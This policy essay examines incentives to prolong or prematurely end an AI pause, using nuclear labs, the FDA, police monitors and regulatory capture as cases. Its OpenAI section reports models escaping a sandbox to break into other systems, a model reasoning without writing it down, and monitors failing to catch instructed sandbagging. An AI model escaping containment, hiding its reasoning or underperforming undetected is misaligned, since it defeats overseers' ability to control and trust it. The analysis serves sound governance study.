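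Congress wrote the process into law in 2002 and added some protections. Each director must use a "red team" that includes experts from the other two laboratories and tries to find fault with the assessment. The commander of US nuclear forces reports separately. The secretaries of defence and energy must forward the directors' reports to the president unchanged, though they can add comments, so a superior cannot quietly soften a warning. The president decides whether to test. Every assessment the government has described publicly has found no technical need for a test.

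Some historical evidence supports the suspicion that self-interest affects these verdicts. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore told him that the stockpile would not stay reliable without them. Norris Bradbury, a former director of Los Alamos, and the weapons physicists Carson Mark and Richard Garwin wrote to Carter to disagree. Tests were then central to the laboratories' work. After the 1990s, when the laboratories were paid to maintain the stockpile without tests, the directors' view changed, as a theory of self-interest would predict. But computers had also become much faster, and the laboratories no longer had to prove new designs, so the directors might have changed their minds anyway.

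Plutonium ageing is a better test, because the laboratories' data went against their interest. The core of a warhead contains a hollow plutonium shell called a pit. Plutonium decays slowly, damaging its own structure and filling it with helium, and earlier estimates gave pits a minimum life of 45 to 60 years. In the early 2000s the government wanted a large new pit factory and a new warhead, and a short pit life would have strengthened the case for both. The laboratories made plutonium age faster by adding an isotope that decays more quickly. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances, reviewed the results in 2006 and concluded that most types of pit would last at least 100 years, and that there were ways to deal with the exceptions.

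The laboratories' own results supported the same conclusion, even though the laboratories had an interest in new production work. This is good evidence for the power of professional norms, though the scientists also knew that JASON would read their data. JASON's review also counts against the claim that only insiders can judge. A small group that had done none of the experiments was able to review them, but it had clearances and a well-defined physics question, and few questions about AI alignment are as well defined.

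In 2009 JASON found that the kind of refurbishment already under way could keep the warheads going for decades with no expected loss of confidence. The three laboratory directors replied, in letters to a congressman, that the public summary understated the difficulties. They wanted freedom to make larger changes to the warheads, which would also have meant more work for their laboratories. Both sides had seen the classified evidence, so they disagreed largely about how much uncertainty to tolerate, which outside review couldn't settle.

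In 2019 JASON criticised the low priority given to research on plutonium ageing over the previous decade, and urged the government to restart pit production while that research caught up. An outside panel can assess the experiments a laboratory has done, but it cannot do the missing ones itself. A preparation body that controls the research programme therefore has some control over which questions anybody can answer, even if it has no say in the verdict.

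In late October 2025, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests then planned would not involve nuclear explosions. Arguments for explosive tests have focused mostly on Russia and China, which American officials suspect of small secret tests, and much less on whether American warheads work. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, has long argued that China, which has conducted about 45 tests, would learn more from a return to testing than the United States would.

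The annual assessments bear on only part of that debate, and the laboratories' interest makes them less persuasive even there. Anyone who wants to test can point out that laboratories funded to avoid tests would naturally find tests unnecessary. The finding may be correct, and JASON's reviews are a reason to think it is. But people may not believe a body with a stake in its verdict even when it is right, and a politician looking for a reason to ignore the verdict can cite that stake.

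### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, stood to gain from resuming. It and its rival Anthropic were both preparing for expected share offerings, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and Anthropic had just said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI could lose customers and investors during a long pause, so its b was presumably negative.

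In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by earning rewards. The halt lasted two weeks and covered the company's latest models intended for release. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

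A separate reason for caution came on August 7, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. At that level a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It told the US government voluntarily, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

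OpenAI published more details on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained smaller models, checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. Under new requirements it had set itself, code written by a model would have to run in stronger isolation, and one breach should not be enough to give a model unauthorised access to the internet. Automated monitors would watch all training and testing in which the stronger models used tools. If a monitor raised a top-priority alarm, staff would be expected to stop the run unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

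The large run restarted on August 28, once the new requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released Astra on September 3. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so the restart and the release were separate decisions. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed the release by some weeks.

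#### Who wrote the condition and who signed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, required OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until the company had specified safeguards and security standards fit for that level. The framework did not specify them, as the 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already pointed out. OpenAI therefore wrote much of the condition for ending its pause after the pause had begun, when it could see how much time and money each requirement would take. It was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

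Read literally, that line of the framework lets the halt end once OpenAI has specified a standard, even if the model doesn't yet meet it. Another part is stricter and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. OpenAI decides whether either condition is met. It also treated the pause as partial, since Astra work that met the new requirements continued.

Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members to one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without the group if necessary. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

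OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that the group made a recommendation on Astra's release and the leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI did not say who had approved the restart on August 28. It is also not entirely clear how the staff who produced the evidence were organised. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that the research leaders for the various risks all reported to its head of safety.

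Under the framework, the board is the only check that the chief executive does not appoint. But the chief executive's decision stands unless the board steps in.

#### What outsiders could check

Outside organisations tested Astra before its release. Irregular, a security company, set it 226 hacking challenges. Astra solved 86, while OpenAI's previous leading model solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but when OpenAI's own experts gave Astra a hardened browser and operating system, it broke into both. OpenAI's verdict on the danger was thus more alarming than Irregular's results alone would have supported. Since that verdict brought costs and delays, it is some evidence of OpenAI's honesty.

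The evidence that Astra was safe enough was harder to check from outside. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It found that Astra could do much more reasoning than earlier models without writing it down, and was better at controlling what it did write. The institute could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, and it made no overall claim about whether monitoring would catch the model.

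OpenAI published its own test results, including the unfavourable ones. The company built decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. The previous model tried to in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But when researchers told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, the monitors mostly failed to detect it, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. A model that can underperform unnoticed could make any safety test less informative. On September 9, six days after the release, the company added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that Astra was reliable in all settings.

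The restart on August 28 depended on the environment in which OpenAI trains its models, meaning its isolation, network controls and monitoring, as well as on the model itself. Outsiders could read descriptions of these controls, but OpenAI reported no outside inspection of them when it announced the restart. It also published no results showing what evidence of alignment had been enough for the large run to go ahead. The full report on Astra's safeguards stayed inside the company, partly because attackers could use some of the details. When OpenAI announced the new controls, Forlini said it was hard to tell whether they were adequate without a full technical account of the July incident.

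OpenAI could have sought an outside opinion but was not required to. The Preparedness Framework lets the advisory group decide whether to seek independent expert review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, likewise provides that the company "may" consult external experts.

By the model's logic, the two halves of this episode deserve different amounts of trust. OpenAI paused even though this set back its own work, which suggests that it took the danger seriously. Pausing may also have served its interests. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. Even so, the company gave up weeks of work that it wanted to do.

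The restart is much less informative, because it was what OpenAI wanted. Outsiders could not tell from what they saw whether the company was 95 percent sure of its safeguards or only 75 percent sure with a threshold of 70 percent, since it would have restarted in either case. A few months without an incident would not settle the question either, because restarting at 75 percent confidence works out three times in four.

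In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to strengthen public institutions so they could evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. Evaluations before deployment would add outside judgement to a decision like the September 3 release, but they would come too late for the August 28 decision about whether to train the next model.

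## The incentive to prolong a pause

Unlike OpenAI, which wanted its pause to end, the staff of the invented Preparation Agency might want theirs to continue, because their jobs may last only as long as the pause does. They would also take more blame for a disaster after an early restart than for cures that the pause delayed. If they met their goal, they might look for another rather than close the agency. These motives need different remedies. For example, a guaranteed salary removes the fear of losing a job but not the fear of blame.

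### Budgets and jobs

The best-known theory of the self-interested agency comes from William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), Niskanen argued that the head of a public bureau tries to maximise its budget. Salary, reputation, power and patronage all tend to grow with the budget, and so does the amount of good that a sincere head can do. The bureau also has an advantage over the legislature that funds it, because it knows what its work costs and has a fair idea of what legislators would pay. It can therefore offer them a whole programme at a single price, which they can only accept or reject.

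Suppose the agency costs $2 billion a year, and legislators value the first year of preparation at $3.5 billion, the second at $2.5 billion, the third at $1.5 billion and the fourth at $0.5 billion. They would do best to stop after two years, when they would have paid $4 billion for work worth $6 billion. But if the only choice is a four-year programme or nothing, they lose nothing by accepting, because four years of work are worth $8 billion and cost $8 billion. The pause then lasts twice as long as is best for them. Niskanen found the same doubling whenever the value of extra work falls in a straight line and its cost per unit is constant, as long as legislators still put some value on the last units.

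The agency would not openly make such an offer to legislators who vote on the budget every year, as in the invented case. But it could get the same result by overstating what a third year would achieve, since legislators have no good way to check.

Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger objected in *Toward a General Theory of Managerial Discretion* (1974) that Niskanen's bureau spends all its money on output, leaving nothing for its managers to enjoy. They thought managers would rather maximise the slack, the money left after the minimum cost of the work. It might pay for extra staff, travel or a comfortable pace. In the example, the slack is largest at two years, when the legislators would pay up to $6 billion for work that costs $4 billion. An agency that wanted slack would therefore finish on time but charge more than the work costs.

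Niskanen later accepted much of this criticism, but it is less reassuring about a pause with a fixed yearly budget. If the agency receives $2 billion a year for work that it could do for $1.5 billion, each extra year of the pause gives it another $500 million of slack, and both theories predict that it will delay the end of the pause.

In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that a bigger budget mostly helps junior staff, and only if the agency spends the money on itself. In his view, senior officials care more about interesting work close to political power, and will shrink their own organisation to get it. From 1988 the British government moved most civil servants from direct management by central ministries into separate executive agencies. Top officials put up little resistance, which is hard to explain if they wanted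 the largest possible organisations. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap also reported in 1989 that American federal employees gained little in salary when their agencies grew.

If Dunleavy is right, a preparation body's incentive to prolong a pause depends on its form. The head of a small office that gives grants to universities would lose little when the pause ended, although the universities might lobby to keep it going. A laboratory with 1,500 employees would have more to lose, but some of those employees would not. An alignment researcher could probably join an AI company for more money, whereas an inspector who counts chips might have no other job to go to. Both kinds of critic were also writing mostly about the growth of agencies, and people have a stronger motive to avoid losing a job than to avoid missing a promotion.

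### Blame for disasters and blame for delay

An agency with a guaranteed budget might still hold back from ending a pause for fear of being blamed if something went wrong. The best evidence comes from drug approval. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration, complained in 1974 that he could not find a single case in its history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug. Hearings criticising approvals, he said, were too frequent to count.

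Journalists can find and interview the victims of a harmful drug. People who die while a good drug awaits approval usually appear to have died of their disease, and their families blame nobody. The rewards are also uneven. In 1962, President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, for refusing to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. A reviewer who approved a useful drug six months early would be unlikely to receive similar recognition.

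Congress tightened the approval rules that year. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had since fallen by more than half, and that patients had lost more from this than they gained from avoiding useless medicines. His estimate is open to dispute because drug discovery also slowed in other countries. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), by Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, compares the two errors more directly by calculating what chance of approving an ineffective drug would do patients the least harm overall. The usual limit is 2.5 percent. The paper puts the best limit at about 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but finds the usual limit too loose for some milder diseases. The FDA was therefore too cautious in some cases but not all, and it took too little account of the harm that waiting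 does to patients.

People who know they are waiting can press a regulator to act sooner. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency soon created quicker routes to approval. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found in 2002 that the FDA tended to approve drugs sooner when the patients were well organised. Few patients would campaign to end an AI pause, because nobody knows which diseases AI would have cured or when. Shareholders in AI companies would know much better what the pause was costing them.

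Some extra caution is justified if premature release does more harm than needless delay. Fear of blame distorts the decision only when the difference in blame between the two errors is larger than the difference in harm. It also does little to deter the worst outcome, since nobody would be left to assign blame after human extinction. A director who fears blame would worry most about a serious but survivable accident, such as a cyberattack traced to a newly permitted model, and might keep the whole pause in place to avoid one.

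### What happens when the goal is met

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938, and it raised money to fight polio through the March of Dimes. In April 1955 a large trial showed that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, whose development the Foundation had funded, worked. The sociologist David Sills, who was studying the Foundation's local branches at the time, reported in *The Volunteers* (1957) that many volunteers valued the organisation for more than its fight against polio, and predicted that it would find a new purpose. In 1958 the Foundation announced that it would take on birth defects and arthritis, and it still exists as the March of Dimes.

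Not every organisation manages this. The Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s, declined after Congress created Social Security. Some of its remaining clubs turned to card games and selling vitamins.

The Foundation in Sills's case did not delay the vaccine, though the case is often told as a warning about organisations that try to outlast their purpose. It paid for the 1954 trial, which involved about 1.8 million children, and committed $9 million to buying vaccine before it knew the results. People may be quite willing to finish work on one cause if they expect to find another.

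The Foundation, however, never had power over anyone else's work. If its power to keep swimming pools closed had depended on polio remaining a threat, its search for a new purpose would have mattered to swimmers. A preparation body that solves alignment and then takes up unemployment does no harm if it studies unemployment after the pause, but it causes needless delay if it persuades legislators to make unemployment another condition for ending the pause.

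### Police monitors

Court oversight of American police departments provides a more direct test of the money motive. When a department has repeatedly violated people's rights, a lawsuit often ends in a consent decree, a court order that lists the reforms both sides have agreed to. The judge appoints a monitor, who inspects the department and reports whether it has complied. The city pays the monitor until the judge ends the oversight, so a monitor who reports full compliance is likely to lose the contract.

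Monitoring teams typically cost a city $1 million to $2 million a year, according to American Police Beat (2021), which cites the Washington Post. The Marshall Project's *Federal Oversight of Police Has Cost Cleveland Millions* (2022) reports that oversight lasted 12 years in Los Angeles and 13 in Detroit. According to the Albuquerque Journal, Albuquerque had paid its monitoring team more than $10 million when it asked for a 40 percent cut, from just under $1.6 million a year to $960,000. The city eventually agreed to pay more than $1 million.

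#### Twenty-three years in Oakland

The longest case began in 2003 in Oakland, California, after a rookie officer reported that colleagues were beating and framing people. The city settled a private class action and accepted 51 reforms. The plaintiffs' two lawyers expected the oversight to last five years at most, according to KTVU's *Oakland police in compliance with all 51 reforms*.

Robert Warshaw, a retired police chief, later became the monitor. East Bay Express' *Oakland City Council Questions Need for Court-Appointed Police Monitor, Delays Renewing Contracts* reports that two companies he owned had received about $6.5 million from Oakland since 2010. Anne Kirkpatrick, Oakland's dismissed police chief, complained that the monitoring was a million-dollar contract and asked, "Where is the incentive to find you in compliance?" (KTVU's *Ousted Oakland police chief*). LeRonne Armstrong,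 the next permanent chief, made a similar complaint, and KTVU's *Where was Oakland Police Commission during latest OPD setback?* says that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and two former councillors agreed. In *LeRonne Armstrong Lawsuit Against City of Oakland and Sheng Thao* (2024), Armstrong put the total cost of monitoring at nearly $20 million.

The two chiefs describe a real incentive, but they don't show that Warshaw acted on it. Both had lost their jobs and had reasons of their own to blame the monitor. The department's conduct also explains much of the delay. The Marshall Project reports that the judge agreed in May 2022 to end the oversight after a one-year probation. During that year, investigators found serious failures in how the department handled officer misconduct. Oakland fired Armstrong in 2023 after an inquiry found that he had covered up misconduct, according to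 ABC News' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026). The department had 16 chiefs during the oversight, and that turnover probably added to the delay.

In May 2026 Warshaw reported that Oakland had completed all 51 reforms, which brought the end of the contract closer, but in September reported that the police department had slipped again and was no longer finishing 85 percent of its serious misconduct investigations within 180 days. The police chief admitted the slip, and some civil rights groups, which had no monitoring contract to protect, wanted at least another year of oversight. Both facts count against seeing the September report as the monitor's last attempt to keep the work. Judge William Orrick ended the oversight anyway, saying the court should "get out of the way".

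Other places also suggest that oversight can last for reasons besides the monitor's incentives. In Maricopa County, Arizona, where Warshaw is also the monitor, the sheriff's office has failed to clear its backlog of misconduct cases, which ProPublica identifies as one of the main reasons it hasn't complied. In Baltimore, Judge James Bredar refused in October 2026 to release the police from their consent decree until they dealt with a shortage of officers and overhauled their disciplinary system (Mann, 2026, *Officer shortage, backlog of misconduct cases holding up Baltimore Police consent decree*). As a federal judge, Bredar earns the same salary with or without a consent decree. Monitors can also have more work as a city improves, since there is more to check. A spokesperson for Chicago's monitoring team said its workload "increases with each level of compliance", in a Chicago Tribune story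 carried by ArcaMax.

#### The 2021 reforms

The Justice Department changed its rules in response to the complaints. Its *Review of the Use of Monitors in Civil Settlement Agreements* (2021) drew on more than 50 meetings with monitors, police chiefs, campaigners and others. Most participants thought consent decrees had worked, but many wanted the department to dispel the impression that monitoring was becoming a "cottage industry".

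The new rules called for a yearly cap on monitors' fees and encouraged unpaid or discounted work. Government lawyers would also consider flat fees instead of hourly billing. A lead monitor could serve only one city at a time and would need the judge's approval to continue after two or three years. Monitors would have to publish their bills and methods.

Several changes concerned how a decree ends. Within five years, a judge would hold a hearing where the city could present its progress and ask for release. Monitors could stop inspecting any part of the decree the city had complied with for long enough, and the city would gradually take over the checking. Merrick Garland said in *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks* (2021) that monitors "must be incentivized to efficiently bring consent decrees to an end".

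The rules applied only to future decrees, so they did not affect the existing ones in Oakland, Baltimore or Cleveland. The monitoring profession also remained fairly small. The advisory group for a monitoring guide published by the federal Bureau of Justice Assistance included deputy monitors from Albuquerque and Cleveland and a consultant who worked on the teams in both Baltimore and Cleveland.

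#### One result, hard to read

Springfield, Massachusetts, agreed to the Biden administration's first settlement of this kind in April 2022, according to the Justice Department. The decree provided for a hearing after four years, a year sooner than the new rules required. The oversight ended in May 2026, almost exactly on time.

The last few months were rushed, however. In December 2025 the monitoring team still listed 21 of the agreement's 293 paragraphs as needing work. Its complaints included poor use-of-force investigations, witnesses who were never interviewed, and officers who had not turned on their body cameras, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Springfield Police Department*. On April 27, two days before the fourth anniversary, the team reported that Springfield had met every requirement. The city and the federal government asked the judge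 to end the decree the same day.

The agreement required either two years of compliance or two years of sustained improvement in how the police used force. Springfield could hardly have complied with everything for two years if 21 paragraphs were outstanding four months earlier. The United States and City of Springfield's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion to Terminate Consent Decree* (2026) also relies on sustained improvement and cites some evidence of it. The firearms unit at the centre of the case used less force in 2024 than in 2023 and drew no complaints in either year. The deadline may have helped the city finish, or encouraged the monitors to be lenient.

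Politics makes the case even harder to interpret. The Trump administration began abandoning police consent decrees in 2025, and the monitors' contract was due to end in April 2026, according to WAMC's *Consent decree demanding extensive reforms at Springfield PD comes to an end* (2026). Proposed decrees for Louisville and Minneapolis might have tested the new rules in larger cities, but the government dropped both, partly because of what it called "expensive independent monitors" (*U.S. Department of Justice's Civil Rights Division Dismisses Biden-Era Police Investigations*). In February 2026 it joined Cleveland in asking a judge to end a decree more than ten years old, although the monitor had not yet found the work complete (Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Joins Cleveland in Seeking End to Police Consent Decree*, 2026).

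There is good evidence that monitors have an incentive to prolong oversight, but very little that they have done so. A proper test would compare similar cities whose monitors were paid in different ways. The 2021 rules might have made that possible, but they applied to too few cities.

### How often agencies close

If government agencies hardly ever close, we might expect a preparation body to outlive its purpose too. Herbert Kaufman made the classic case for the longevity of agencies in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He found that 148 of 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 (85 percent) still existed in 1973.

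David Lewis reached a very different figure in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), finding that 62 percent of the federal agencies created from 1946 onwards had gone by 1997. Much of the gap comes from the choice of agencies. Kaufman started with agencies that existed in 1923, which had already survived their early years, and looked mainly inside the large executive departments, whereas Lewis followed agencies from their creation. A new preparation body would be more like the agencies in Lewis's sample, so his figure is the better guide.

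Most new agencies disappear, but that isn't entirely good news for anyone worried about needless delay. Staff who know this have more reason to put off a finding of readiness than staff whose agency could never close. Lewis also found that agencies were more likely to close when their political opponents came to power. An election might therefore end the Preparation Agency, and perhaps the pause with it, while the audits still caught only six models in ten. The figures show that agencies often close for political reasons even when they want to survive, but they don't show that agencies close when their work is done.

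### Could a pause become indefinite?

A pause could also outlast its purpose even if the people paid to prepare did nothing to prolong it, as Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 percent. He defined an indefinite pause as legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end date, though they need not last for ever. Advanced AI here means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. The range is a personal judgement and covers all the ways such restrictions might come about, so it is not the chance that a temporary pause would become indefinite.

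Barnett describes three routes to a lasting pause. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could regulate it so strictly that the rules amount to a ban, which Barnett thinks happened to new nuclear power stations in the United States. Or they could extend a temporary pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out.

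Barnett thinks an AI pause would tend to continue because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions. A condition like PauseAI's demand for provable safety could therefore go unmet for decades. Restarting would also look more frightening each year, because faster chips would make a sudden jump in AI capabilities more likely. People who want to protect their jobs or dislike change would also join the coalition for keeping the pause.

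The historical evidence is mixed, as Barnett says. Scientists quickly lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, and the United States also ended its 2014 pause on funding research that makes viruses more dangerous. Germany's nuclear phase-out is a weaker example than it looks, because the country had decided on it in 2002 and did not postpone it until 2010. The whaling moratorium, which was due for review by 1990 and is still in force, is closer to what Barnett fears.

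Several readers replied that competition would end an AI pause. One argued that as the ability to build advanced AI spread to countries with laxer rules, governments would feel pressure to resume to avoid falling behind. Barnett partly agrees, and thinks maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state. Another reader answered that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause before accepting that. A third objected that a pause needn't stop everything, since experts could approve particular systems as they became safe. Barnett also denied having claimed that a short pause was very likely to become indefinite.

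These replies are stronger against a pause of centuries than against one of 15 years, which would be long enough to count as indefinite under Barnett's definition.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a post from August 2026, makes a harsher case. Its author supported a pause before talking to antra, a pseudonymous contributor to the research group Anima Labs. Antra called it a "pipe dream" to do the science during a pause and then restart safely, because politics would make restarting "virtually impossible". Antra argued that industries threatened by AI would support the restrictions for their own benefit, and that no expert committee could resist the political pressure. Everyone could foresee this, so ambitious people and governments would start cheating early. Antra doubted that any government could control AI training for more than three or four years before the cheating began.

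The predictions that a pause would never end and that it would fail within four years are compatible, because a law can stay in force while people break it. Law-abiding companies would then wait indefinitely while secret projects went ahead with less oversight, which would be worse than an ordinary needless delay. Supporters of a pause also have a reason to care about how it ends, because governments will be less willing to accept restrictions that they expect to be permanent.

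Commenters disagreed with most of this. One expected people to want to restart once they had good reason to trust the AI systems. Another pointed out that a data centre using several gigawatts is hard to hide, though antra replied that research into more efficient AI would need far less power. After the discussion, the post's author was less keen on a rapid pause but still wanted the option, with the legislation drafted well before an emergency.

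Neither Barnett nor antra says much about the salaries of people paid to prepare. If they are right about the politics, changing how those people are paid would remove only one of several causes of delay, though it is the cause that the drafters of a pause can most easily control.

### Paying for preparation without paying for delay

A cap on fees, the remedy in the 2021 police rules, reduces what a delay costs but doesn't remove the monitor's incentive to prolong it. A monitor in Albuquerque who accepted $960,000 a year instead of $1.6 million would still have lost that income by finishing. The Justice Department suggested linking the cap to the city's progress. That would give monitors a reason to find improvement if the cap rose as the city improved, or a reason not to find it if the cap fell.

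Legislators could instead guarantee funding past the exit, for example by promising the agency's 1,500 employees two years of salary after a finding of readiness. At an assumed $300,000 per person per year, this would cost $900 million, less than half the cost of running the whole agency for one needless year. The staff would then lose little by finishing early, but they would also gain little, so the agency might settle into the comfortable pace that Migué and Bélanger described. A guarantee that ran to a fixed date would work only until that date approached. A guarantee also would not remove the fear of blame, which alone could prevent a finding of readiness under the threshold formula given earlier.

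Another option is to give the organisation a role after the pause ends. The Resolution Trust Corporation, which the US government created in 1989 to sell the assets of failed savings banks, had a closing date set by law. Congress later brought the date forward by a year, and the corporation closed at the end of 1995. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a permanent agency that had supplied many of its staff, took over the remaining work. A preparation body could similarly become the inspector of AI companies after they resumed, as the department in the Sanders–Casar bill would. But its staff might then finish preparing too soon if the new job was larger or better paid, and they would have a reason to write exit conditions that required a lot of permanent inspection.

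Payment on completion gives a body the strongest incentive to work towards an exit. In 1995 the US Energy Department estimated that cleaning up Rocky Flats, a contaminated former nuclear weapons plant in Colorado, would take about 65 years and cost $37 billion. Under a later contract, the company doing the work earned more if it finished early and under budget. It finished in 2005, more than a year ahead of the contract's target, and the whole clean-up cost about $7 billion. The early estimate may have been much too high, and the government had also settled for less than a complete clean-up, under standards that allowed more plutonium to stay deep underground than near the surface.

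Federal and state regulators had agreed on those standards and could measure the plutonium in the soil. A preparation body paid a bonus for making AI safe would have a similar reason to do no more than the exit condition required, but nobody could measure an AI's hidden goals as reliably as plutonium. Legislators could withhold the bonus for five years in case the finding of readiness proved wrong. That would discourage mistakes that came to light within five years, but the staff would keep the bonus if a flaw took six years to appear.

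## The incentive to certify early

A bonus for finishing gives a preparation body a reason to hurry, but legislators choose whether to offer one. Whoever certifies that the pause can end also faces pressure that legislators do not choose, from companies waiting to resume and from politicians who have promised a short pause. This applies even to a certifier that does none of the preparation.

### Lobbying and capture

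*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (George Stigler, 1971) explains why regulators often favour the companies they regulate. A few companies with a lot at stake can easily organise, while each voter has little at stake and rarely finds it worthwhile to follow the subject. Suppose that in the invented country, resuming a year early is worth $10 billion to an AI company and costs each of 100 million households the equivalent of $200 in added risk. The public loses $20 billion, twice what the company gains. But the company could justify spending up to $100 million to raise the chance of an early restart by one percentage point, while no household would spend more than $2 to lower it by as much.

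In one test, Stigler used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, and farmers with trucks wanted high ones. States with more trucks on farms set higher limits, as did states where trains mostly made long journeys, on which trucks could not yet compete. A group's influence therefore depended on how much it had at stake in each state, and an industry could lose to a well-organised opponent.

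Stigler also thought that many industries wanted regulation because it kept new competitors out. An AI company with a comfortable lead might likewise want a pause that preserved its lead, while the companies just behind it would want to resume. A certifier might therefore get conflicting advice from the industry, at least until a competitor outside the pause threatened all of them.

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó reviewed the research on capture in *Regulatory Capture* (2006) and found that the theory was much more developed than the evidence. Capture is hard to measure because a decision that pleases an industry may also be right. AI companies, for example, would welcome a finding of readiness whether or not it was true.

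*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, avoided this problem by comparing supervisors who rated the same banks. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered the banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. The state supervisors' leniency seemed to come mainly from concern for the local economy, and partly from having fewer resources. A government whose economy relied on AI companies might be lenient with them for the same reason, even without lobbying.

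Companies can also spend on elections, and so can their opponents. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Political groups with opposing views on AI regulation had spent heavily on the race, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

### Jobs and information

Officials may go easy on a company because they hope to work there. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann reported in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and to other firms they might have hoped to join. Agarwal and colleagues, however, found no sign that such hopes explained why the state bank supervisors were lenient.

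Job prospects can even make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, studied 336 lawyers at the main US financial regulator. Their results mostly fit the idea that lawyers who wanted private jobs pursued cases more aggressively to show their skill, though some subgroups looked more lenient. An AI company might likewise pay well for a former official who had been hard to satisfy. But it would hire few people until it could train frontier models again, so staff at the certifying body would have better job prospects after certifying readiness.

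Certifiers' dependence on the industry for information may matter more than their dependence on it for jobs. The companies own the most capable models and understand them best. The US government lets Boeing employees do some of the certifying of Boeing aircraft for a similar reason. A company whose safeguards fail half the time could run ten tests and submit only the five it passed, and a certifier can demand all ten only if it knows they exist. A certifier that also relies on the company for early access or computing power has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

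### How waiting adds to the pressure

The incentive to certify early grows as a pause goes on, because the companies' losses grow. Their chips become obsolete, investors lose patience, and competitors outside the pause catch up. If the certifier shares some of those losses, or answers to someone who does, its private gain from a continued pause (b in the earlier threshold formula) becomes more negative. With the same illustrative costs, it would certify at 80 percent confidence if b were −1 and at 60 percent if b were −3.

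Public attention, by contrast, would probably fade during a pause. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the political scientist Anthony Downs described a common cycle in which the public becomes alarmed about a problem, discovers what solving it would require, and gradually loses interest. Pew Research Center found in 2026 that 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. A successful pause would stop the advances that worried them, so they would have less reason to write to a legislator in its fourth year.

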